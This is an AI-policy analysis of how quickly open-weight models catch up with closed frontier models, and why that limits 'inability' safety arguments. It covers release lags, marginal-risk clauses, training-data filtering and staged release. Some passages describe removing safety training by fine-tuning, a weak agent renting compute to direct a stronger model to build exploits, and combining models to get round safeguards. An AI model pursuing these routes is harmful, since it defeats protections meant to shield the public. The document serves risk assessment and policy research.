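Much of the recent progress of open models has come from further training of existing base models, which avoids the slow and expensive work of training a new one. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it released GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the extra training raised the score on Z.ai's internal coding benchmark by 50%. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3, and Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it is a further-trained version of the earlier model.

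An open developer with a good base model can therefore respond to a closed release within two or three months. If it needs a new base model, it can take much longer. DeepSeek took 15 months to follow R1 with a model built on a new architecture. This helps explain why the lag changes in jumps and why a single release can halve it.

Post-training also makes the lag uneven across tasks. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the result, as it can for mathematics, code and many exploits. It is harder to apply to laboratory skills, or to work whose quality becomes clear only after weeks. An open developer may catch up in a few months on tasks that a program can score and remain far behind on the others.

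Methods also spread when developers publish them, as DeepSeek did with R1 and again with V4. The technical details it published for V4 included a way of handling very long inputs with a fraction of the computation V3 needed. In the Council's article, Chris McGuire takes this as a sign that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with closed American ones in algorithmic efficiency. McGuire also notes that V4 was only narrowly ahead of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and that the gap within China was much smaller than the gap between China and the United States. Published methods may be one reason the gap within China is so small, since they help open developers keep up with each other. Closed developers can read the same papers without publishing their own discoveries, so openness alone doesn't remove their lead.

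Closed developers can also use their best models to speed up research before anyone else has access to those models. McGuire thinks this may already be widening the gap. If so, it is counteracting the faster copying by open developers, which shortens the lag.

### Computing power

McGuire credits American chip export controls with much of the lead, which was then about seven months, and argues that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. DeepSeek acknowledged that it couldn't offer V4 Pro to most of its customers because it lacked chips. US officials say that DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and the company's report doesn't identify the chips it used.

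Matching an existing capability level takes much less computing power than reaching it first. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the ECI. Better algorithms, published methods and distillation could each explain part of the difference in computing power. Only a severe chip shortage could stop a developer from repeating a year-old result, though a milder shortage could still delay its attempt to match the newest one.

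Access to chips doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Amazon, an American company that the export controls don't restrict, released Ergo almost six months behind the frontier, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had been about two months behind. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its computing capacity, or it may have had less experience with the necessary training. OpenAI plainly chose to publish a weaker open-weight model than it could have. Its gpt-oss scored 140.8 on the ECI, and two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150.0.

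### When developers choose to release

Because the lag runs between release dates, it also depends on how long each developer holds its model back. Suppose that a closed developer has a model for a time *d*_closed before releasing it, and an open developer has its own for a time *d*_open. The time between the moments when the two developers actually reached the capability is then

measured lag + *d*_closed − *d*_open.

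If a closed developer releases its model four months after finishing it, and an open developer releases a matching model one month after finishing it, then a four-month lag between the releases means the open model was finished seven months after the closed one.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Counting from the release instead of the announcement makes the lag almost four months shorter, and OpenAI must have had the model before either date. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka's index comparison includes only closed models that the public could use, so it leaves out Mythos Preview.

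The size of this error depends on the ability. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GPT-5.5 came out only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so leaving out Mythos Preview barely changes the measured lag in that kind of programming. In exploit development, Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5, so leaving it out hides a lead that had existed since April. If closed developers withhold more models because those models are dangerous, the measured lag will shrink most for dangerous abilities, even if open models get no better.

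Open developers have so far delayed their releases by much less. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. Without that wait, the lag would have been 52 days instead of 64. Z.ai's safety work on GLM-5.3 added about two weeks.

An open developer can also try to hold back one ability and release the rest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking skills by cutting hacking data before it published the weights. This could make the lag in cybersecurity longer than the 64 days on the general index. How long the extra lag lasts depends on how hard it is for others to train the skill back in, and Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench without changing the base model.

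## Why a short lag limits inability arguments for every developer

A company can check a developer-level inability claim by testing its own models, but it can do little to keep the ecosystem-level claim true, because a single open-weight release with the dangerous capability, from any developer, makes that claim false. By early December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the general index Raschka used, and Barry had put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. With lags this short, the ecosystem-level claim fails soon after the leading closed developer gives up its own inability claim.

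### When the two claims end

The argument has four steps:

1. A closed model reaches a dangerous capability level, so its developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the capability.
2. An open-weight model reaches the same level after the lag.
3. Nobody can enforce monitoring, account bans or access limits on downloaded weights.
4. A model with the capability is now usable without enforced safeguards, so the ecosystem-level claim is false.

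If the leader's claim ends at T_closed(*c*), the ecosystem-level claim therefore ends at

T_ecosystem(*c*) = T_closed(*c*) + L(*c*).

Suppose the best closed model is six months away from the threshold. The ecosystem-level claim will hold for another 18 months if the lag is 12 months, but for only 10 months if the lag is 4. Testing the best closed model would not reveal this difference, because it is equally far from the threshold in both cases.

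| Position of the leading closed model | 12-month lag | 7-month lag | 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the threshold | 18 months left | 13 months left | 10 months left |
| At the threshold | 12 months left | 7 months left | 4 months left |
| Three months past the threshold | 9 months left | 4 months left | 1 month left |

The bottom row matters most when evidence takes a long time to gather. If a three-month laboratory trial started when a closed model reached the threshold, it would leave one month to act on the result.

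These are the latest dates on which the claim can end, for a given lag. It ends sooner if somebody steals the closed model's weights, or if the closed developer's safeguards don't work.

An inability argument also stops holding at a different time for each capability, because the lag differs between them. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities. A regulator who wants to know how long the argument will hold for biology needs a lag measured in biology, where the evidence is limited.

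### Will an open model follow?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so few developers can afford to build one. But once one developer has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, so a growing number of developers can build a model that provides this help.

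The 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains part of this with two effects of better training methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets more out of the same budget. The biggest spender reaches a new capability first, and developers with moderate budgets reach it later, when the leader already has stronger capabilities.

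If the computing power needed for a given capability level halved every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach that level about 27 months later (8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27) through efficiency gains alone. The measured lag is much shorter, so open developers are probably also gaining a lot from published methods and from the outputs of closed models.

None of this guarantees that somebody will publish the weights. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought China might soon change its rules because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up so quickly. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag on Raschka's index in early December would have been at most 177 days, which is how far behind Amazon's Ergo was. The ecosystem-level claim would then have lasted up to three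 months longer, at least for general ability. Ergo may be weaker or stronger at the dangerous tasks than its general ability suggests. A new rule also wouldn't affect weights that people outside China had already downloaded.

Developers can also publish a model without a particular skill, as Moonshot says it tried to do with hacking in K3.1 Pro. The second step therefore describes a pattern that has held so far, but that governments and developers could break for a particular capability.

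Equal test scores do not necessarily mean equal harm. This common objection applies to closed models as well. If a test makes models look more dangerous than they are, the closed developer gives up its inability claim too early, and the ecosystem-level claim also appears to end too early. Correcting the test would make both dates later and leave the interval between them unchanged, unless open models do worse in practice than closed models with the same scores. There is some sign of this in long network attacks, where GLM-5.2 was further behind than on short tasks. The objection is weaker for exploit development, since GLM-5.3 has already produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox.

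### What developers lose when they publish weights

Once the weights are public, the developer can never again monitor users or withdraw the model, and some people take advantage of this. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found many open-weight models fine-tuned specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

A developer can take a closed model offline if its safeguards fail, and the ecosystem-level claim may then become true again, but the claim stays false after an open release.

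*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that attackers can fine-tune closed models too, if the developer sells fine-tuning. It cites Qi and colleagues, who undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. It concludes that restricting open weights doesn't fix the more fundamental weakness.

Fine-tuning is a real weakness in a closed model's safeguards, but the developer can screen the training examples, reject the job, or stop offering fine-tuning for its most capable models. If it does none of these, people can use its model without enforced safeguards, and the ecosystem-level claim stops holding on the same day as the leader's. So if the objection is right, the claim stops holding sooner than the sum above suggests.

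### Who can use the weights

Anyone can download a large model, but not everyone can run it. The weights alone take up roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it needs 160 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of two large AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1,400 gigabytes at the same compression. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 chips. Hardware requirements are therefore a smaller barrier to running GLM-5.3, although a barrier would be more useful there because GLM-5.3 is the better of the two at building exploits.

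Attackers can also rent the hardware or use a company that already hosts the model. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost less than $50 at the developers' advertised prices with either of the open models AISI tested. Hosting companies could monitor their customers, which would restore some enforced safeguards against misuse by people who can't run the model themselves. But none of the hosts in the Firefox experiment blocked the work. For now, the need for hardware makes misuse of GLM-5.3 more expensive but doesn't delay it much.

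An attacker also needs skill, since an exploit is only one step in an attack. A stronger model helps with some of the other steps, so testing the model alone can't show how much skill its user still needs.

### How long different groups wait

The time a particular group must wait for the capability can also differ from the lag between release dates. A state might steal the closed model's weights months before any open model matches it, while a small criminal gang might need months after the open release to get anything working. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models these differences.

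In the model, a laboratory has a dual-use system and must decide whether to withhold it. Three groups could use it: sophisticated adversaries with the means to find a substitute, opportunistic attackers who act mainly when access is easy, and defenders spread across many organisations. If the laboratory withholds the system, the chance that group *i* has an adequate substitute by time *t* is

1 − e^(−λ_i *t*).

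The rate λ_i covers every route to a substitute, including theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through an intermediary, and rival releases. When the routes are independent, their rates add. Commey's illustrative baseline gives sophisticated adversaries a rate of 0.95 per year (an average wait of just over a year). Defenders have a lower rate, 0.70 per year (an average wait of about 17 months), because they won't steal a model and often can't afford to build one.

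Withholding can therefore delay defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. An immediate open release would raise group i's chance of having the capability a year later by e^(−λ_i). With the baseline rates, that is 39 percentage points for sophisticated adversaries, 50 for defenders, and close to 100 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route to the capability.

Many biology thresholds concern help for novices, who mostly belong to the opportunistic group. They depend on someone publishing weights or on a closed developer's safeguards failing. For them, the release-date lag is usually close to the minimum time they must wait for a capability. The ecosystem-level claim never gave much reassurance about states with good spies.

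A shorter lag also makes the open model's release date a better guide to how long sophisticated adversaries wait for the capability. Suppose they can get a substitute by other routes at a combined rate of 0.95 per year. If the open model arrives after 12 months, they have a 61% chance of getting a substitute first. If it arrives after four months, that chance is only 27%, so most of them would get the capability from the open release.

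Commey also calculates whether giving selected defenders early access helps. They gain a head start only if they deploy their protections before adversaries get a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the public release comes after a time τ, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)),

where λ_S is the rate for sophisticated adversaries. The baseline value of μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders take just under five months on average. If we treat the arrival of a matching open-weight model as the public release, the chance of a head start is 70% with a 12-month lag and 50% with a 4-month lag. With much slower defenders and faster adversaries (μ = 0.5 and λ_S = 4), even a full year gives only an 11% chance.

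The model doesn't imply that laboratories should publish. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32% when he widened them.

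None of the model's rates comes from data. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute and how much harm would come from people who can act only after a public release. The model also assumes that groups acquire substitutes independently. A rival's open release breaks this assumption because it reaches every group on the same day. The model is therefore more useful for the months before such a release than for the day of the release.

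### An inability argument with no end date

Developers who publish weights can rely on little besides inability arguments. A safety case normally covers a limited deployment period, after which reviewers look at the evidence again. An open-weight developer can't choose when deployment ends, because people can run copies of the model for as long as somebody keeps them. The inability argument therefore has to still hold when people apply later training methods and agent software to the model.

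Refusal training doesn't help much with this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes a capability seem to be gone, and a little more training can bring it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning.

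Some researchers try to slow harmful fine-tuning so that an attacker needs many more training steps. But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) acknowledges that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. It distinguishes preventing accidental misuse, where added resistance is useful, from stopping motivated attackers with varying skills and budgets. Slowing a motivated attacker lengthens the lag somewhat, but it doesn't make the model incapable.

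Removing dangerous material before the model learns it comes closer to real inability. The Singapore Consensus cites a 2025 result in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than methods applied after training did. That helps against an attacker with a limited budget. The result doesn't show what an attacker with a much larger budget could achieve, or what the model could do with documents that the attacker supplies.

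Even without fine-tuning, a released model can become more capable in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that reasoning models often do better when they use more computing power on each answer. As computing gets cheaper, the same downloaded weights can solve harder problems for the same money. The assessment gave one developer only 25% for explaining how it accounts for improvements after testing. That developer said it might test more often, or change the score that triggers an alert, if its "safety buffer" became inadequate. An open-weight developer can also repeat the tests, but if the released model fails, the developer can only warn people.

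### Faster progress at a constant lag

The ecosystem-level claim stops holding sooner if open models catch up faster, or if open and closed models both improve faster while the lag stays the same.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. METR (2026) estimates a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, for its own set of mostly software tasks.

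Imagine that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and that the best closed model can manage 10 hours. The leader is two doublings away from the threshold. If *D* is the doubling time, the ecosystem-level claim lasts for another 2*D* + L. The next table keeps the lag at four months and adds a faster case in which the doubling time halves again:

| Doubling time | Leader reaches 40 hours | Ecosystem-level claim ends | Best open model when the leader reaches 40 hours |
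|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | After 16 months | After 20 months | 28 hours |
| 4.7 months | After 9.4 months | After 13.4 months | 22 hours |
| 2.35 months | After 4.7 months | After 8.7 months | 12 hours |

The last column could easily mislead an evaluator. In all three cases, the open model reaches the threshold four months after the leader. But in the fastest case it is much further below the threshold when the leader reaches it, so its margin of safety looks largest. We can't infer much about time from a gap in capability unless we also know how fast models are improving.

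Faster doubling also shortens early warnings. An open-weight model that can complete 20-hour tasks is one doubling below the threshold. If capability doubles every eight months, evaluators who find such a model have eight months before an open-weight model crosses the threshold. If it doubles every 2.35 months, they have about ten weeks, and a thorough evaluation could take several of those weeks.

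The fastest case is only an illustration, but it isn't absurd. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded AISI's 4.7-month trend, although AISI did not know whether they marked the start of a faster one. If other developers don't match one company's faster research, the lag may also grow, which would restore some of the lost time.

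Measurement errors can matter as much as the lag. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between the people who attempted the tasks would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly eight months of progress at METR's long-run rate. Someone who knew the lag exactly could therefore still be nearly eight months wrong about when an inability claim will stop being true. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

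### A weak model stays weak

A developer-level inability claim can still be correct after the ecosystem-level claim no longer holds. Even if GLM-5.3 can build browser exploits, a small translation model may be unable to, and its developer can say so. But the developer can't use that claim as evidence that the public is safe from AI-built exploits.

When a safety case has an unstated premise about the rest of the world, it is easy to confuse the claim that a model's weights lack a capability with the claim that the complete system lacks it. A weak agent that can't write an exploit itself may be able to rent a server, install GLM-5.3 and ask it for one, if the agent has internet access and a budget for computing. The complete system then has a capability that the weak model's weights still lack. An inability argument about that system therefore needs tests in which the agent can use the best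 open-weight model available. It also needs new tests whenever a stronger open model comes out, even if the developer hasn't changed anything.

If a person is misusing the agent, the weak model may add very little, since the person could use GLM-5.3 directly. The weak model matters more if the worry is that the agent will cause harm on its own. The agent would then need to find and direct a stronger model, which could be much easier than writing an exploit. Cutting off the agent's internet access would solve the problem, but the developer would then be relying on control, which it can't enforce if it has published the agent's weights.

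Attackers may also be able to combine models to reach a dangerous capability before any single open model has it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that a weak model paired with a stronger one could do better at a harmful task than either model alone. An attacker might ask a guarded closed model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts and use a weak open model for the openly harmful part. If this works for a dangerous capability, the ecosystem-level claim can fail before the lag is over.

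### Plans that assume few models have the capability

Some safety plans depend on only a few guarded systems having a capability. Fasano and colleagues explain, for example, that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to give trusted defenders a head start before attackers got similar models. They write that those models "have now arrived."

The flaws that defenders fixed during those months stay fixed, so that part of the plan still works. Vetting users no longer stops people who can run GLM-5.3 from using AI to build exploits, although it still keeps them from using the stronger closed models. A company that expected Anthropic to notice attackers and ban their accounts would need another way to detect them. A useful test for any measure in such a plan is whether it would work against someone running the model on their own machine.

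An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further, arguing that governments should prepare for everyone having a model at the level of Mythos 5 on their desk. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies. Things may be heading that way, but few people have a desktop computer that can run GLM-5.3, and it is still far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits.

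Toner also expects dangerous capabilities to spread but thinks delay is worth having. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. AISI likewise treats its four to seven months as preparation time for defenders. Six months may be long enough to fix a list of known software flaws, but it is very short for building vaccine capacity or replacing old hospital computers. Toner admits that the buffer could be too short if progress is fast or several threats arrive together.

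Toner's argument covers only misuse by people. Societies have often adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with AI systems that are more capable than humans and act against human wishes. She is much less confident that a few months of preparation would help with such systems.

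## What can replace inability once an open model has the capability

A developer who wants to publish a model with a dangerous capability can't argue that the model is too weak to cause harm. Developers often argue instead that the release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. This argument can succeed even for a very dangerous model if attackers can already download one that is about as dangerous, because one more may make little difference.

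### The gpt-oss decision

OpenAI used this reasoning in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues explain that because OpenAI could do little after releasing gpt-oss, it gave more weight than it had for earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. By that measure gpt-oss added little, but OpenAI's case also relied partly on inability, since the model seemed to fall short of High even after fine-tuning. A developer whose model had reached High could make only the marginal-risk argument.

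The result depends on what counts as already available. To estimate what an attacker could get from a closed model, for example through jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. This is an upper bound because it assumes o3's safeguards fail completely. If reviewers always made that assumption, an open-weight model that had just caught up with a closed one would never count as adding risk, even if it gave novices their first reliable access to the capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that such comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish.

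### Clauses about rivals

Closed developers can make a similar argument for weakening their safeguards. The marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) applies when a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and must acknowledge the change publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that supports this claim.

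OpenAI still described the policy as the foundation of its approach when it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on 28 May. It applied the policy again in August, when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival constrains OpenAI if the rival is a closed developer with decent safeguards, but hardly at all if the rival has published its weights, because nearly any enforced safeguard is more protective than none. Any constraint then has to come mostly from the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

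Anthropic takes a different approach in the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping or improving its current protections against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, so a rival's open release would not by itself be a reason to drop them. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

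Anthropic may still use marginal risk to justify going ahead when the risk from the industry as a whole is high. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer. Anthropic also commits in the policy to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

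GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewrite that introduced this approach in February, says that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That could start a chain in which each company cites the last one to justify lowering its standards.

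### How small steps add up

Releases can each look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. If every release raises the risk by a fraction *g* over the previous level, the risk after *n* releases is

R_n = R_0 × (1 + *g*)ⁿ.

With *g* at 5%, the risk doubles after about 15 releases. A reviewer who rejected any release that added more than 10% to the risk would approve all of them.

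This happens because the baseline moves. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, but 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for cyber eleven weeks earlier. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, and some capability thresholds already have one. OpenAI's High threshold in biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Developers could also use a fixed baseline for release decisions.

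Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing cumulative trends periodically, but they also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with closed models. A release that exceeds the closed frontier gets the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit, while one well below it gets a simplified evaluation. As the frontier advances, a model of fixed ability moves into the lightest category even though it is no safer than before.

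Weaker models can still do damage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes hacks of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is better at cyberattacks, was already available.

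Defenders of open release reply that withholding one model changes little, because somebody else will publish a similar one. This is persuasive for gpt-oss, since DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 were already out, but much less so for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of capability. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, no other open-weight model was close to it at building exploits. The next strong candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out about two months later, and Moonshot says it reduced that model's hacking skills before release. Withholding GLM-5.3 would probably have delayed open access to this ability by at least two months.

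Another problem with the reply is that every developer can truthfully say its own refusal would achieve little, even if a joint refusal would achieve a lot.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Marginal-risk arguments do not make the model any less dangerous. Developers can try to restore inability by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

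O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of this in 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some on all of it and others on a version without documents related to biological threats. The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. About 8% of the documents in the main training stage contained at least two. The strict version of the filter removed all of these, while a milder version, used late in training, sent them to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

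O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with harmless multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on the original set, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' general knowledge showed no decline.

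The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

But each attempt took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a well-funded group could afford far more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, because the harmless substitute they used and its test questions had together cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

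The models were also small and weak. GLM-5.3 has about 46 times as many parameters. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

OpenAI halved some biology datasets for gpt-oss, with no clear effect. This was a different test from that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove all the relevant text, because half of a large dataset may still be enough to learn from.

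Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. They note that a person who can find such a passage could often read it without the model, which limits the extra danger. The danger would be greater if the model could combine many scattered sources, as ChatGPT Agent did in OpenAI's tests.

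Filtering is less promising in cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can keep a model from learning precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Mythos Preview showed that exploit development can grow out of general skill in coding and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

### Making a trained model resist changes

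Developers can also try to build safeguards into a finished model so that removing them costs almost as much as training a new one. Circuit breaking, the best such method O'Brien and colleagues tested, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. At first it suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did. But it quickly stopped working after ordinary further training on unrelated text, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company that adapts a model could therefore weaken the protection by accident.

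Filtering and circuit breaking are still useful together, because circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use dangerous material supplied in a prompt. The combination resisted attacks best overall, but the strongest combined attack in the study defeated every defence. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology, which worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes increased the models' scores.

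Tse and colleagues warn that some tests make safeguards look more durable than they are. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A safeguard that looks adequate on a small model may therefore have to block much more on a large one. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

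An open-weight developer that filters its training data can claim only that attackers would need more money, data or skill. That claim is useful if the main worry is novices, as it is for many biology thresholds.

### What a staged release buys

A staged release starts with restricted access and ends with public weights. Tse and colleagues place it in the yellow zone, the middle of three. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for modified versions, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access to vetted researchers, approved downloads or its own servers while it evaluates a full release. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The yellow zone has no time limit, so a developer could keep a model there for as long as necessary, or move it out after two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

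A delay before the weights come out helps against cyberattacks if defenders use it to find flaws, write fixes and get them to users. Two weeks helps much less than several months. With the illustrative rates in Commey's model, defenders had a 50% chance of a head start when the wait was four months, and the same formula gives about 9% for two weeks.

Developers of open-weight models could base the delay before release on how long important software takes to update rather than on how long their own tests take. They would also need to give small open-source projects early access, or attackers would find flaws in their code as soon as the weights came out.

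Vulnerabilities to biological attack can't be patched like software. Better vaccines, detection systems and checks on DNA orders would help against misuse of any model, but building them takes far longer than any developer has delayed an open release. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and give policymakers proposals for early detection and response. This could help governments decide which defences to build first, but the defences would still need to be built.

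In biology, a delay is more useful for collecting evidence. A developer could keep the model on its own servers during a laboratory trial with novices and publish the weights only if the model gave them little help. The trial would take months, and the model might no longer be competitive by the end. If the model helped the novices a lot, the developer would have to keep the weights private.

Filtering is therefore better suited to biology, where much of the danger may lie in specialised knowledge, and staging to cybersecurity, where defenders can use the delay to fix vulnerabilities.

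### What governments have done by December 2026

In the United States, pre-release review remains voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's, which gives embedded evaluators employee-like access. It is unclear whether the accord covers open-weight models. CAISI tests such models, as it did with Kimi K3, but testing a model does not give it the power to stop the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that government bodies in both countries have recognised restrictions on open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to impose them.

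Congress has paid more attention to where open-weight models come from. In September it advanced a bill to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November, the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. They concluded that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation.

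Most of these measures address dependence on Chinese suppliers. They would do little to stop an attacker who has already downloaded GLM-5.3, and an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as hard to control. Sharing information about threats could help defenders whatever model an attacker uses, and penalties for distillation might lengthen the lag between closed and open models.

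The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An open-weight developer can evaluate its model before release, but it may never hear about incidents on other people's machines.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, used a little over half that. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the presumption alone will tend to miss developers who match an existing capability with less computing power.

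Chinese policy favours open release. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but that Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. TC260, a national standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

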